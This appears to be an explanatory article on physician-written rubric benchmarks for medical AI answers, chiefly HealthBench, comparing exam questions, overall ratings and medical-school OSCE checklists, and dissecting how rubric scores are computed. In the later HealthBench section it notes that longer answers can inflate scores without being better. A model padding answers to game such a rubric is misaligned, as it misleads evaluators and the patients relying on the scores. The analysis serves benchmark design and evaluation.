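# Physician-Written Rubric Benchmarks: What HealthBench and Similar Tests Measure in a Medical Answer

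## Three ways to grade an open-ended medical answer

A physician-written rubric benchmark tests how well a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answers questions about health. For each question, doctors write a list of short statements, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance", and assign points to each. A grader, usually a second language model, reads the answer and marks each statement as met or not met, and the points add up to a score. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, works this way, and later benchmarks apply the same design to clinicians' own queries and to conversations about mental health.

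Before these lists came a much simpler kind of test, the multiple-choice exam.

### From exam questions to free text

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the preceding five years in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. In 60% of them, researchers had tested their models on public benchmarks of medical exam questions; the rest used hospital data. MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, was the most common choice. Such questions are attractive because each has one correct option, a computer can mark thousands of them in seconds, and the score can be compared with the pass mark for human candidates.

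Models now score above that pass mark. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen current models on 3,076 questions from four exam-style benchmarks. The two best scored 94.7% on MedQA, where human experts score 87% and the pass mark is 60%. The weakest, a small model from 2024, passed with 67.5%. Models still trail experts on MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams; the best model scored 83.8% and experts 90%. But a hospital choosing between models can learn little from a licensing exam that all of them pass.

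The format is a more serious problem than the ceiling. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve of the models the same questions without the answer options, and a judge model compared each free-text reply with the correct option. They left out one benchmark, whose answers are always yes, no or maybe. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost roughly 24 to 40 points, and the two with special medical training lost the most. Some of this drop may overstate the models' weakness, since a question written for four options can have several defensible answers without them, but patients do not supply options either. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on exam questions restructured to weaken guessing strategies, and similarly concluded that standard multiple-choice scores do not reliably reflect medical competence.

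Memorization seems to explain only part of the high scores. When Nananukul and Kejriwal showed the models only the answer options and had them reconstruct the question, the strongest reconstructed about one in four, which suggests that they had seen those questions before. But for every model, the largest group of questions was the one it answered correctly but could not reconstruct.

Alaa and colleagues see no particular reason to read a model's exam score the way we read a person's, even if the model has never seen an exam paper. A licensing exam is a proxy for clinical ability that examiners refined over decades by observing people, and people who pass have normally also spent years on hospital wards, which a model has not. Their remedy is to check whether a model's MedQA score predicts its accuracy on the records of real patients. Kucharski makes the point in *Benchmark bickering* with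 OpenEvidence, a company that announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam. He asks whether people would have counted a bad score against the company's tool or against the exam.

Testing models on the questions that patients actually ask avoids some of this, but a question such as a worried relative's about what to do next has no answer key. Nananukul and Kejriwal's experiment still had a key and only hid the options from the models. For free text there may be no single correct output, as McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) note in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*. One could write a reference answer and use long-established software to measure how closely each reply resembles it. Older measures count the short runs of words that two texts share, so they can give a correct answer a low score because of its phrasing. Newer ones turn texts into numerical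 vectors and compare meaning, but according to McKinney and colleagues they can overlook negations and numbers. They can therefore rate "do wait" and "do not wait" as similar. Because of these limits, a person or a model has to read the answer and judge it.

### One question, graded three ways

Suppose someone asks, "My father is 68 and has had a tight pain in his chest for half an hour. He says it's indigestion. Should I give him an antacid and wait?"

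Answer A says in two sentences that this could be a heart attack and that the user should call an ambulance now. Answer B is longer and more helpful in tone. It mentions a possible heart attack and recommends keeping the father seated, giving him an aspirin unless he is allergic, and waiting fifteen minutes for the antacid to work before calling an ambulance.

A clinician could give each answer an overall rating, say from 1 to 5. Answer A might get a 4 because it is correct but lacks detail, and answer B a 2 because the delay could kill the patient. The clinician can weigh that delay against the answer's useful advice even if nobody told her to look for it. But the number doesn't show her reason, and a colleague may use the scale more leniently. Researchers often try to make ratings more consistent by splitting the scale into dimensions and describing each score. In *Benchmark evaluation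 of large language models for clinical decision support*, a study of headache management, raters scored six dimensions from 1 to 5, and a 4 for diagnostic thinking meant "more rational than irrational (>75% rational)". Rationality can't be counted as a percentage, so the raters still had to use their own judgment. Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed how people evaluate health answers from language models and found the methods insufficiently standardized.

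Or the clinician could see both answers side by side and choose the better one. Here she would pick A. The main appeal of this method is that a strict doctor and a lenient one can agree without sharing a scale. But the choice only ranks the two answers. Answer A might be excellent or merely less dangerous than B, and clinicians must make new comparisons for each new model. Rating a whole answer and choosing between two whole answers are both forms of *overall judgment*, in which a clinician gives a single verdict without scoring separate items.

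The remaining method is to list in advance what the answer should and should not contain. Each statement on the list is a *criterion*, which a *grader* (a person or a language model) marks as met or not met. A criterion's points are its *weight*. A *penalty criterion* has negative points, so an answer that meets it loses points. The full list for one conversation, with its points, is the *rubric*. A rubric for the chest-pain question might look like this:

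| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | met | not met |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | +5 | met | met |
| Suggests aspirin unless the father is allergic | +3 | not met | met |
| Tells the user to keep the father seated | +2 | not met | met |
| Advises waiting to see whether the antacid helps | −8 | not met | met |

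*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) gives the usual formula, which adds up the points of all the criteria an answer meets and divides by the sum of the positive points. Here the positive points total 20. Answer A earns 15 points and scores 0.75. Answer B earns 10, loses 8 to the penalty, and scores 0.10.

This is *additive scoring*, in which points earned on one criterion can make up for points missed on another. Suppose the rubric's author had forgotten the penalty and added three more helpful items worth three points each, such as gathering the father's medicines, noting when the pain began, and having someone stay with him. Answer B tells the family to wait, but if it included all three items, it would earn 19 of 29 points (0.66) and beat answer A, which would earn 15 of 29 (0.52).

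*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows three levels of grading from educational assessment. Holistic grading gives an answer a single verdict, analytic grading scores it on each of several dimensions (as in the headache study), and atomic grading breaks the assessment into yes-or-no propositions. The paper classifies HealthBench as atomic.

### Standards and rules

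Lawyers have long debated a similar choice. A legislature can forbid driving faster than 50, which is a *rule*, or driving at an unreasonable speed, which is a *standard* that states the aim and leaves its application to judgment. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of the choice, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a judge decides the content of a standard afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did.

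"Answer as a good clinician would" is a standard in this sense, and a clinician applies it by judging the answer as a whole. "Tells the user to call an ambulance" is a rule. A physician who writes a rubric decides what counts before the answers exist, so the grader only has to check each answer against the rubric.

Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards carries over quite well. Rules typically take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret and apply. A physician needs time to write a good rubric for a conversation, but only has to write it once, and it can then be used to grade every answer that any model gives. With overall ratings, a clinician has to review each new answer. McKinney and colleagues call human review within a clinical workflow the gold standard, but name scale as one of its limits.

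The other large gain is consistency, for which there is some direct evidence. In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, Metwally and McDuff (2025) describe a Google comparison of rating scales and yes-or-no criteria on questions about diabetes, heart disease and obesity. Raters agreed with one another significantly more when they used the yes-or-no criteria. The full list of criteria was too long for people to work through, so the researchers dropped those irrelevant to each question. With the shorter list, raters took about half as long as they did with the rating scales.

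The same team also generated answers for 141 people with metabolic conditions, with and without using their health data. An automated grader using the yes-or-no criteria reliably gave lower scores to the answers written without the data, while the rating scales gave smaller and less consistent differences. Google was testing its own method, however, and this test covered only one kind of flaw, missing health data. Agreement between raters also doesn't show that an answer is correct, since two raters will nearly always agree on whether it mentions an ambulance, even if an ambulance was the wrong advice. Metwally and McDuff acknowledge that the more nuanced rating can sometimes be useful.

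A rubric also shows where an answer gained and lost points. The developers of the model behind answer B can see that it missed ten points for the ambulance and lost eight for the antacid, which a rating of 2 out of 5 would not have shown them.

How much of this a benchmark achieves depends on the wording of its criteria. Dhole and colleagues give "appropriately recommends urgent care" as an example of a criterion that seems clear but leaves much undecided. The grader has to decide what "appropriately" means when marking each answer, so by Kaplow's definition the criterion is still a standard, even if it appears in a rubric. When the grader is a language model, its interpretation fills in what the physician left undefined.

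Dhole and colleagues tested grading with broad criteria on HealthBench questions, pairing a physician's answer with one that a model had written to fit the wrong rubric. A fairly small language model, marking both against broad one-sentence criteria, gave the physician's answer the higher score in 52% of pairs, barely better than chance. GPT-5.5, choosing between the answers directly and without criteria, picked the physician's in 64%. The researchers also had language models turn the criteria into computer programs, which leave a grader no discretion. On a set of argumentative texts, the best program reached 91%, against 76% for the worded criteria, but the best on HealthBench reached only 53%. This suggests that making criteria explicit is not enough for grading medical answers, though the test assumes that the physician's answer is the better one. The results are not evidence against HealthBench's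 own rubrics, which physicians wrote separately for each conversation.

The writer of a rule cannot foresee every case. Legal scholars call a rule overinclusive when it catches cases outside its purpose and underinclusive when it misses cases within it. A physician writing a rubric is better placed than a legislator because she has the patient's question in front of her, but she cannot see the answers, including those from models that do not exist yet. An answer to the chest-pain question could meet every positive criterion in the table and also recommend taking ten aspirin tablets at once. The table has no penalty for that, so the answer would score a perfect 1.0, though a clinician giving an overall rating would notice the problem immediately. Another answer might mention calling an ambulance only in its last line, after eight paragraphs on acid reflux, and still get the full ten points.

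A plain list of weights also represents conditions poorly. The aspirin is worth mentioning mainly as something to do once the ambulance is on its way, but an additive rubric gives three points for it whether or not the answer says to call the ambulance first. Dhole and colleagues make the more general complaint that judging an answer can involve prerequisites, alternatives and overrides, which a flat checklist cannot represent.

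Cases are therefore needed to show whether replacing judgment with rules works well for medical answers. Do physicians agree when they mark the same criterion, and does a model grader agree with them? Are the criteria right, and how do doctors score when they write the answers? Does training a model to meet the criteria improve its answers or only its scores? Can criteria be used to grade conversations about suicide or grief well, when tone may matter as much as content? Above all, do rubric scores rank answers in the same order as clinicians' overall judgments, and do people who receive the higher-scoring answers end up better off? Medical schools were asking some of these questions about the checklists used to grade their students long before language models existed.

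## Checklists and overall ratings in doctors' own examinations

In the traditional clinical examination for medical students, two examiners watched a candidate with a few patients and agreed on a mark. The mark depended heavily on which patients and examiners the candidate got, and two examiners who saw the same performance often marked it quite differently. In the 1970s, teachers at the University of Dundee in Scotland began to replace this examination with the *objective structured clinical examination*, or OSCE. Candidates rotate through a series of timed stations, doing a task at each, such as taking a history from an actor who plays a patient. *A new approach to a final examination in surgery* (Cuschieri, Gleeson and colleagues, 1979) describes an early version with 20 stations, which Dundee used for its surgery finals.

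At some stations an examiner marked the candidate against a checklist. One early checklist, for examining the pulse and listening for a faulty aortic valve, had nine yes-or-no items, such as whether the candidate had felt the pulse in both arms, counted the rate with a watch, and sat the patient up to listen. The examiners soon added a middle box for steps attempted but done badly, and a five-point grade for general proficiency. The OSCE therefore combined a checklist with an overall judgment almost from the start, and medical educators have argued ever since about which to trust more. They usually call the overall judgment a *global rating*, which may be a single grade or a few broad scales. Examiners can use the same scales at every station, while each task needs its own checklist.

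### One performance, two scores

In *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales*, Regehr and colleagues (1998) had 53 surgical trainees perform simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations. At each station, one surgeon completed a checklist for the operation and then gave a global rating, while a second surgeon gave only a global rating. The researchers measured how consistently trainees performed across stations, using a coefficient that approaches 1 when the same people do well at every station. It was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for the ratings that followed a checklist, and 0.85 for the ratings alone.

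Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the trainees' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71%. The pattern was very similar when the researchers used the scores to predict independent assessments of the operations' outcomes. Filling in a checklist first did not make a surgeon's global rating more reliable or valid.

Hodges and colleagues (1999) compared medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and practicing family physicians at two psychiatry stations. The family physicians received the highest global ratings but the lowest checklist scores. Wood and Pugh (2019), in *Are rating scales really better than checklists*, describe this as the most frequently cited study behind what became the doctrine that ratings reflect growing expertise and checklists do not. Because the study covered only two stations in one specialty,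 it is weak evidence for such a general claim.

Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, pooled results from 45 studies of simulated clinical tasks, with 1,819 trainees. Checklist scores and global ratings correlated at 0.76, so each accounted for 58% of the variation in the other. Agreement between examiners was about the same, at 0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for ratings. Ratings were still more consistent across stations, at 0.80 against 0.69. Wood and Pugh report that 25 of the studies in the review found no difference in how well the two methods distinguished levels of training, while seven favored ratings and two favored checklists. But in 39 of the 45 studies, the same person filled in both forms. An examiner who has just ticked nearly every box will probably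 give a high rating too, which could make the two methods look more alike than they are.

Wood and Pugh then tested the doctrine at the University of Ottawa, where internal medicine residents sit a nine-station OSCE every year. They used three years of results, with 73 to 86 residents a year. If the doctrine is right, ratings should rise with each year of training while checklist scores stay flat. This happened at one of the 27 stations, while both rose equally at 13. About half of the stations, including all three that tested communication, showed no gain on either measure, so those stations could not distinguish between the two methods. Here too the same examiner completed both forms, which Wood and Pugh call a major limitation.

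Results from single examinations can differ greatly from the average. Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, found a correlation of only 0.19 between checklist scores and global ratings on an emergency care course. They estimated that a reliable result would take five to 13 examiners with checklists and four with rating scales. Yet for simulated pediatric emergencies, *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* reports agreement between examiners above 0.9 with either method, if the instruments are well designed and the examiners are trained.

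Checklist scores and global ratings can also correlate strongly but lead to different pass decisions. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* found a strong correlation between the two in a final-year OSCE in Rwanda, but global ratings were on average ten points higher. With a fixed pass mark, a student could fail on the checklist and pass on the global rating, even if both methods ranked the students in the same order.

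### What checklists do well

Checklists have a smaller advantage over overall ratings in agreement here than in Google's comparison for health answers. Ilgen and colleagues suggest that physician examiners may share a view of good performance, and that technical skills may be easier to score consistently than communication, for example. In either case, examiners would disagree less even without a checklist, so it would have less disagreement to remove.

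A checklist also helps an examiner who does not know a procedure well follow it step by step. It may reduce the need to train examiners and, like a rubric, give more useful feedback, though Ilgen and colleagues want more research on both. But a medical school has to validate each checklist separately, and the choice of items is a matter of judgment.

In *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?*, Chumley (2008) considers checklists ideal for skills with one best sequence of steps, such as starting an intravenous line or preparing an airplane for takeoff. Taking a history is different because no two students will ask a patient the same questions in the same order.

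### Why experienced doctors can lose points

The usual explanation for the family physicians' low checklist scores is that they needed less information. A student who meets an unfamiliar problem works through every question she has learned, while an experienced doctor may recognize the likely diagnosis early and ask only the few questions needed to confirm it or rule it out. If the checklist gives a point for each reasonable question, the student scores higher.

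Checklist scores also may not reflect why a student asked a question. Chumley describes two students who ask a patient with a headache about nausea and changes in vision. One asks because something the patient said made her think of migraine, the other because he asks every patient the same questions. Both get the points, though a physician watching would see that the first student is reasoning at a higher level. Chumley adds that when experts write a checklist together, they end up with the items they can all agree on, and many of these are routine questions, such as when the symptoms started, that require no knowledge of the particular illness.

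The direct evidence for this explanation is weaker than its popularity suggests. For *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues filmed 14 students, 14 residents and 14 family physicians in two 15-minute interviews each and classified everything they said. Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the family physicians'. The family physicians spent more of their time on things like empathic comments, information and summaries. This fits the explanation, but the differences were subtle, and only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between the groups. The researchers wanted examiners to give credit for the sequence and organization of questions, but acknowledged that the patterns they had found were not easily counted.

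Some of the problem may lie in the checklists of the time. Wood and Pugh note that the stations in the 1999 experiment were aimed at students, and that checklists, including Ottawa's, have since moved from exhaustive lists toward the key features of a case. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research on physical examinations that supports this change. In that research, checklists limited to items that help decide between competing diagnoses gave scores that generalized better than those from checklists that rewarded thoroughness. An expert has little reason to skip such items, because she needs them to make the diagnosis.

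### How two medical schools combine them

The University of Leeds now uses both checklists and overall ratings in its final-year OSCE. A typical station has about 13 checklist items, according to *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020). Some items combine several simple steps into one task, such as prescribing, which the examiner marks at three levels. An important item might earn 0, 2 or 4 points for "not done", "done" and "done well". The examiner sees only letters beside the options and so does not know how many points each is worth.

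Homer and colleagues rescored one year's results with simple weights to see whether these points mattered. Eight students, or 3%, would have had a different result. The overall pass rate barely changed, but the researchers estimate that these eight made up about 30% of the students near the pass mark. The original weights also matched examiners' global grades more closely. Similarly, the choice of weights in tests of language models might seldom close the gap between a strong model and a weak one, but might sometimes reorder models with nearly equal scores.

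Leeds also uses the global grade to set the pass mark. Besides completing the checklist, the examiner grades each student on a five-point scale from fail to excellent. For each station, the school fits a line through the students' checklist scores and grades, and the pass mark is the checklist score where the line crosses "borderline". If a checklist is unusually hard, good students score lower on it and the pass mark falls too. Ottawa combines checklist and rating scores into one station score, using proportions set by a committee, and uses a separate global rating to set the standard.

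Neither arrangement fully solves the problem with additive scoring shown in the chest-pain example. According to *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals*, a candidate can miss something essential and still pass the station. Some schools require candidates to pass a minimum number of stations, but this only stops a good performance at one station from making up for a bad one at another.

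### From a station to a written answer

The expertise explanation applies only partly to written answers. An OSCE checklist for a patient interview covers much of what a doctor does to reach a diagnosis, and she can skip a step if she already knows enough. A rubric like the one for the chest-pain question mostly covers what the family is told. A cardiologist who recognized a heart attack at once would still tell them to call an ambulance. But she might well leave out gathering the patient's medicines or noting when the pain began, and if the rubric gave points for those, she would lose them by being brief. This is one possible reason physicians' own answers score low on some AI rubrics.

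Being thorough also takes a model much less time than it takes a medical student. In a ten-minute station, every routine question takes time the candidate needs for something else, but a language model can add ten more suggestions in a second or two. Other weaknesses of checklists should matter less in a benchmark. Ilgen and colleagues suspect that checklist scores vary between stations partly because every station has a different checklist. Most of this variation should average out in a benchmark, which can have hundreds of questions compared with an examination's twenty stations. A general tendency to reward thoroughness would not average out, because it would push scores in the same direction on every question.

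Ilgen and colleagues pooled studies that mostly tested technical skills such as surgery and endoscopy, and they warn that their findings may not apply to cognitive tasks. In Ottawa's structured oral stations, residents explain how they would gather information, reach a diagnosis and plan treatment, which is probably closer to writing an answer. Performance improved with training at ten of the 12 oral stations, and checklists detected the improvement as well as ratings did. This is encouraging for rubrics, at least those that concentrate on the key features of a case, though specialists in internal medicine marked these stations.

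Regehr and colleagues also used experts (qualified surgeons) for their global ratings, so their results are weak evidence for having a language model rate whole answers instead of marking criteria. If anything, a grader with less clinical judgment than a surgeon should benefit more from a checklist, as examiners unfamiliar with a procedure seem to.

A benchmark that uses only a rubric also lacks the global grade that examiners at Leeds and Ottawa give each performance alongside its checklist score. The schools can compare the two to find stations where they don't match, and revise the checklist. They can also use the grade to work out what checklist score is good enough. A benchmark's developers have to set that standard in some other way, for instance from the scores of physicians' own answers.

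## HealthBench: from a conversation to a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, resembles a large written OSCE, with 5,000 health conversations as its stations and a separate checklist, or rubric, for each. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries, and that the rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. Each conversation ends with a message from the user. The model under test has to write the best reply it can, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then marks the reply.

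OpenAI published the conversations, rubrics and code, so other developers can test their own models. A HealthBench score depends on which conversations OpenAI chose, what the physicians asked for in each one, and how the grader marks and adds up the points.

### Where the conversations came from

Most of the conversations in HealthBench are invented. OpenAI names two sources: synthetic generation, in which a language model writes the conversation, and human adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model fail. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), who compare HealthBench with their own Chinese benchmark in *ClinConsensus*, mention a third source, prompts seeded by searches. They add that OpenAI filtered the results for quality.

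OpenAI wanted the conversations to resemble real use, so the users include both lay people and health professionals, writing in several languages about many specialties. But OpenAI also selected the conversations for difficulty. This keeps the benchmark useful for longer, but it also means that a score of 60% doesn't estimate how well a model handles everyday health questions, most of which are probably easier.

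The conversations fall into seven themes. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark for the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, gives the size of each:

| Theme | What the model has to do | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Adapt to local care and resources | 1,097 (21.9%) |
| Responding under uncertainty | Handle ambiguous symptoms and changing medical knowledge | 1,071 (21.4%) |
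| Expertise-tailored communication | Match what the user already knows | 919 (18.4%) |
| Context seeking | Notice missing information and ask for it | 594 (11.9%) |
| Emergency referrals | Recognize emergencies and direct the user to the right care | 482 (9.6%) |
| Health data tasks | Write clinical documents and work with health records | 477 (9.5%) |
| Response depth | Give the right amount of detail | 360 (7.2%) |

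Every conversation counts equally in the final average, so larger groups of conversations affect it more. A model that scored zero on all the emergencies and 0.60 on every other conversation would still score 0.54 overall.

### Which health problems they cover

The themes describe situations rather than illnesses, so a conversation about global health could concern malaria or a sprained ankle. To identify the illnesses, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, translated the non-English conversations into English, then used language models and medical text software to extract diseases, symptoms, treatments and drugs. A manual check of 100 conversations found no missed terms.

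Fewer than half of the conversations, 2,270, mention a disease. Together they mention 674 different diseases, from all but one chapter of the International Classification of Diseases. The most common is hypersensitivity (allergic reactions), with 162 mentions, followed by dehydration with 104 and diabetes with 94. Postpartum depression and pregnancy have 74 each, and migraine, stroke, high blood pressure, anxiety and viral infections complete the top ten. About a quarter of the conversations involve more than one specialty.

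Liu and Liu note that this distribution does not match how common the diseases are in clinics. They call it "query-driven" and argue that it captures patients' concerns, while MedQA follows the medical curriculum. Allergic reactions and dehydration are prominent, for instance, which makes the benchmark suitable for testing how a model handles urgent questions from the public. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, similarly told Fierce Healthcare that HealthBench covers situations outside health systems and so complements a Stanford benchmark of clinical tasks.

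But calling this the patient's voice seems generous. Liu and Liu list the mostly synthetic conversations as a limitation, because real patients change the subject, use idioms and raise unexpected concerns. The frequencies also partly reflect what OpenAI had a model write and which conversations the company kept. Postpartum depression comes up more often than high blood pressure (68 mentions), which is unlikely to be true of the health questions people actually ask.

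Some groups of patients appear rarely. Only 1,030 conversations mention the patient's age. The patient is under 18 in 36% of these and over 65 in only 14%, although older people are among the heaviest users of health care. A model that overlooked the risks of taking several drugs at once, a common problem in old age, might lose few points.

The conversations are less international than the list of physicians suggests. Shah praised the benchmark's breadth and mentioned 49 languages, but that figure presumably counts the languages the physicians speak, since Liu and Liu found 32 in the conversations. English accounts for 85% of the conversations, Spanish for 3.8% and Portuguese for 3.5%. The other 29 languages share 387 conversations, an average of about 13 each, which is too few to show whether a model answers worse in any one of them.

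HealthBench also has little coverage of rare diseases. Liu and Liu found 57 of them, mentioned 176 times in total, or about three times each. They consider this too few and propose adding more than 500 conversations about very rare conditions. It is debatable whether a benchmark for general health questions needs that many, but the current number is too small to support any claim about how a model handles a particular rare disease.

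Most conversations are also short. They average 108 words, and a quarter have 18 or fewer. The benchmark grades only one reply per conversation, so it cannot test whether a model follows up on a treatment that failed or keeps track of a patient who moves from one specialist to another.

### What the criteria ask for

The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to Zheng and colleagues, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. OpenAI also assigns each one to an *axis*, which is the kind of quality it measures. Inspect Evals lists five axes, with their shares of all criteria:

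| Axis | What it covers | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Whether the answer is thorough enough | 39% |
| Accuracy | Whether the medical content is correct and based on evidence | 33% |
| Context awareness | Whether the answer responds to the user's situation and asks for missing details | 16% |
| Communication quality | Whether the answer is clear and uses suitable vocabulary | 8% |
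| Instruction following | Whether the answer does what the user asked while staying safe | 4% |

Completeness is the largest axis, with almost five times as many criteria as communication quality, though the axes' shares of the points may differ from their shares of the criteria. A physician writing down what a good answer contains will naturally list things to include. Medical schools' early OSCE checklists similarly rewarded students for asking every reasonable question.

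The axes help a developer find out why a model loses points. Two models with the same overall score may have different weaknesses. For example, one may leave out important facts while the other rarely asks for missing information. But safety has no axis of its own, so no single axis score shows how often a model gives dangerous advice. An answer that leaves out necessary advice to go to the hospital could lose points for completeness, accuracy or context awareness, depending on how the physician phrased the criterion and how OpenAI classified it.

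Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 consensus criteria recur across many. These cover important behaviors that several physicians agreed on, such as responding appropriately in urgent situations or adapting to local health care. *HealthBench Consensus* grades answers on these criteria alone, in the 3,671 conversations where at least one applies. The consensus criteria depend less on one doctor's preferences, but they also cover much less of what makes a particular answer good.

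*HealthBench Hard* uses the full rubrics on 1,000 especially difficult conversations. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models when the benchmark came out, scored 32% on them, compared with 60% on the full set. Hard leaves room for models to improve, while the best models now almost always pass Consensus, which checks whether they do what physicians agree they should.

### How the points become a score

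The grader never sees the whole rubric. For each criterion, it receives the conversation, the answer and that one criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. A typical answer takes about 11 such decisions, and a full run of the benchmark takes around 50,000. A physician would need months for this, which is the practical reason for using a model. (Whether the model marks answers as a physician would is a separate question, which researchers can test by having both mark the same answers.)

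As in the first section, each answer's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, including penalties, divided by the total positive points available. The benchmark score is the average of these scores across all conversations.

This example and its criteria are invented. A user writes that he has felt pressure in his chest for twenty minutes and asks what it could be. One answer explains the possible causes in detail, while a shorter one tells him to call emergency services.

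| Criterion | Weight | Detailed answer | Brief answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | +10 | not met | met |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | +6 | met | not met |
| Gives correct advice about aspirin | +5 | met | not met |
| Uses plain language | +4 | met | met |
| Advises waiting to see whether the pressure passes | −8 | not met | not met |

The positive points total 25. The detailed answer earns 6, 5 and 4 points, so it scores 15/25, or 0.60. The brief answer earns 10 and 4 points, so it scores 14/25, or 0.56. The detailed answer scores higher even though it omits the most important thing the user needs to hear.

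In the earlier chest-pain example, this happened because the rubric writer had forgotten a penalty. Here the rubric includes a sensible penalty for advising the user to wait, but it doesn't apply to the detailed answer, which fails to mention the ambulance but never advises waiting.

The physician can't solve this by giving the ambulance criterion more points, because it already has the maximum of 10. Adding other useful criteria would make the problem worse by reducing the ambulance criterion's share of the available points. The physician could instead add a criterion worth −10 for failing to recommend emergency care, which would reduce the detailed answer's score to 5/25, or 0.20, and leave the brief answer at 0.56. But this requires the physician to foresee which omissions would make an otherwise good answer useless.

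Because the points earned in each conversation are divided by the total positive points available, a conversation with a short rubric counts as much as one with a long rubric. A five-point criterion is therefore worth half the score if the positive points total 10, and a twelfth if they total 60. Penalties also weigh more when fewer positive points are available. If there were only five, an answer that earned none of them and met a single −10 criterion would score −2.0.

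Inspect Evals keeps such negative scores when it averages the conversations. It *clips* only the final average, so a result below 0 becomes 0 and one above 1 becomes 1. Suppose a third answer to the chest-pressure question uses plain language, advises waiting, and does nothing else on the list. It earns 4 points, loses 8 and scores −0.16. If the same model scores 0.60 on another conversation, its average over the two is 0.22. Clipping each conversation at 0 would have raised this to 0.30, the same average the model would have received if its third answer had been useless rather than harmful.

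A reported score of zero can therefore mean that the average was negative. GPT-4o scored 0.0 on HealthBench Hard in the results OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models. Its answers may have lost more points to penalties than they earned, or the average may have been just above zero and rounded down.

Inspect Evals estimates the precision of a score by *bootstrapping*. It draws a random sample of conversations from the results, with repeats allowed, and computes the average score. It does this 1,000 times to measure how much the average varies. In runs with 250 conversations, the standard error is about two percentage points. With all 5,000, it should be around 0.4 points, so gaps of less than a point between two models may well be due to chance. The standard error covers only the variation that comes from which conversations are in the set, so it would not reveal whether the criteria consistently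 favor long answers.

### What an average can hide

Models with similar overall scores on the Consensus subset can differ widely in how they handle urgent situations. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it reported HealthBench Consensus scores of 91.5% for o1 and 92.8% for o3. On the consensus criteria for urgent situations, however, it reported an error rate of 18.5% for o1 and only 3.4% for o3. The rate was 20.6% for GPT-4o and 0.4% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. Someone choosing a model to advise people with possible emergencies would care much more about these error rates than about a 1.3-point gap on the whole subset.

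Overall scores and Consensus scores can also rank models differently. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b scored 42.5% on the full benchmark, slightly above o1's 41.8%, but only 82.6% on Consensus, compared with o1's 91.5%. It therefore missed about twice as much of what physicians had agreed on, and seems to have made up for it with points from the criteria written for individual conversations. Because scoring is additive, points gained on some criteria can offset points lost on others, both within a single answer and across the whole benchmark.

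Breakdowns also have limits. Only 482 conversations belong to the emergency theme, so error rates for urgent situations are based on far fewer answers than the overall score. OpenAI chose which breakdowns to publish for its own models.

### Scores since the launch

When HealthBench launched, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o 32% and o3 60%. OpenAI reported 67.2% for GPT-5 when it released the model in August 2025. Scores seemed to be rising quickly toward the top, as they had on the exam benchmarks.

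OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a document about the model's safety published in April, acknowledges that HealthBench can reward longer answers. A longer answer may contain more useful information, but it also has more chances to meet positive criteria, so a developer could raise its scores by lengthening answers without improving them. OpenAI measured the effect by running several of its models at different verbosity settings, and it now adjusts every score for length.

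The length adjustment is linear. An answer of 2,000 characters, about 300 words, keeps its score. For every 500 characters beyond that, OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points out of 100 on the full benchmark, and it adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The rate is 3.92 points on Hard but only 0.20 on Consensus. The Consensus rate may be lower because the criteria reward specific behaviors more than additional content, or because models scoring around 95 have little left to gain.

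OpenAI also switched to an updated implementation of the benchmark and recomputed the scores of earlier models, so the figures below are not comparable with those from 2025. GPT-5's score dropped from 67.2 to 63.1 before any adjustment for length. The most recent scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card appeared in early September, but OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores later that month because it had run the original tests with the wrong configuration.

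| Model | Unadjusted score | Mean answer length (characters) | Adjusted score | Adjusted score on Hard | Adjusted score on Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 34.7 | 95.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 25.4 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 34.3 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 29.1 | 96.3 |
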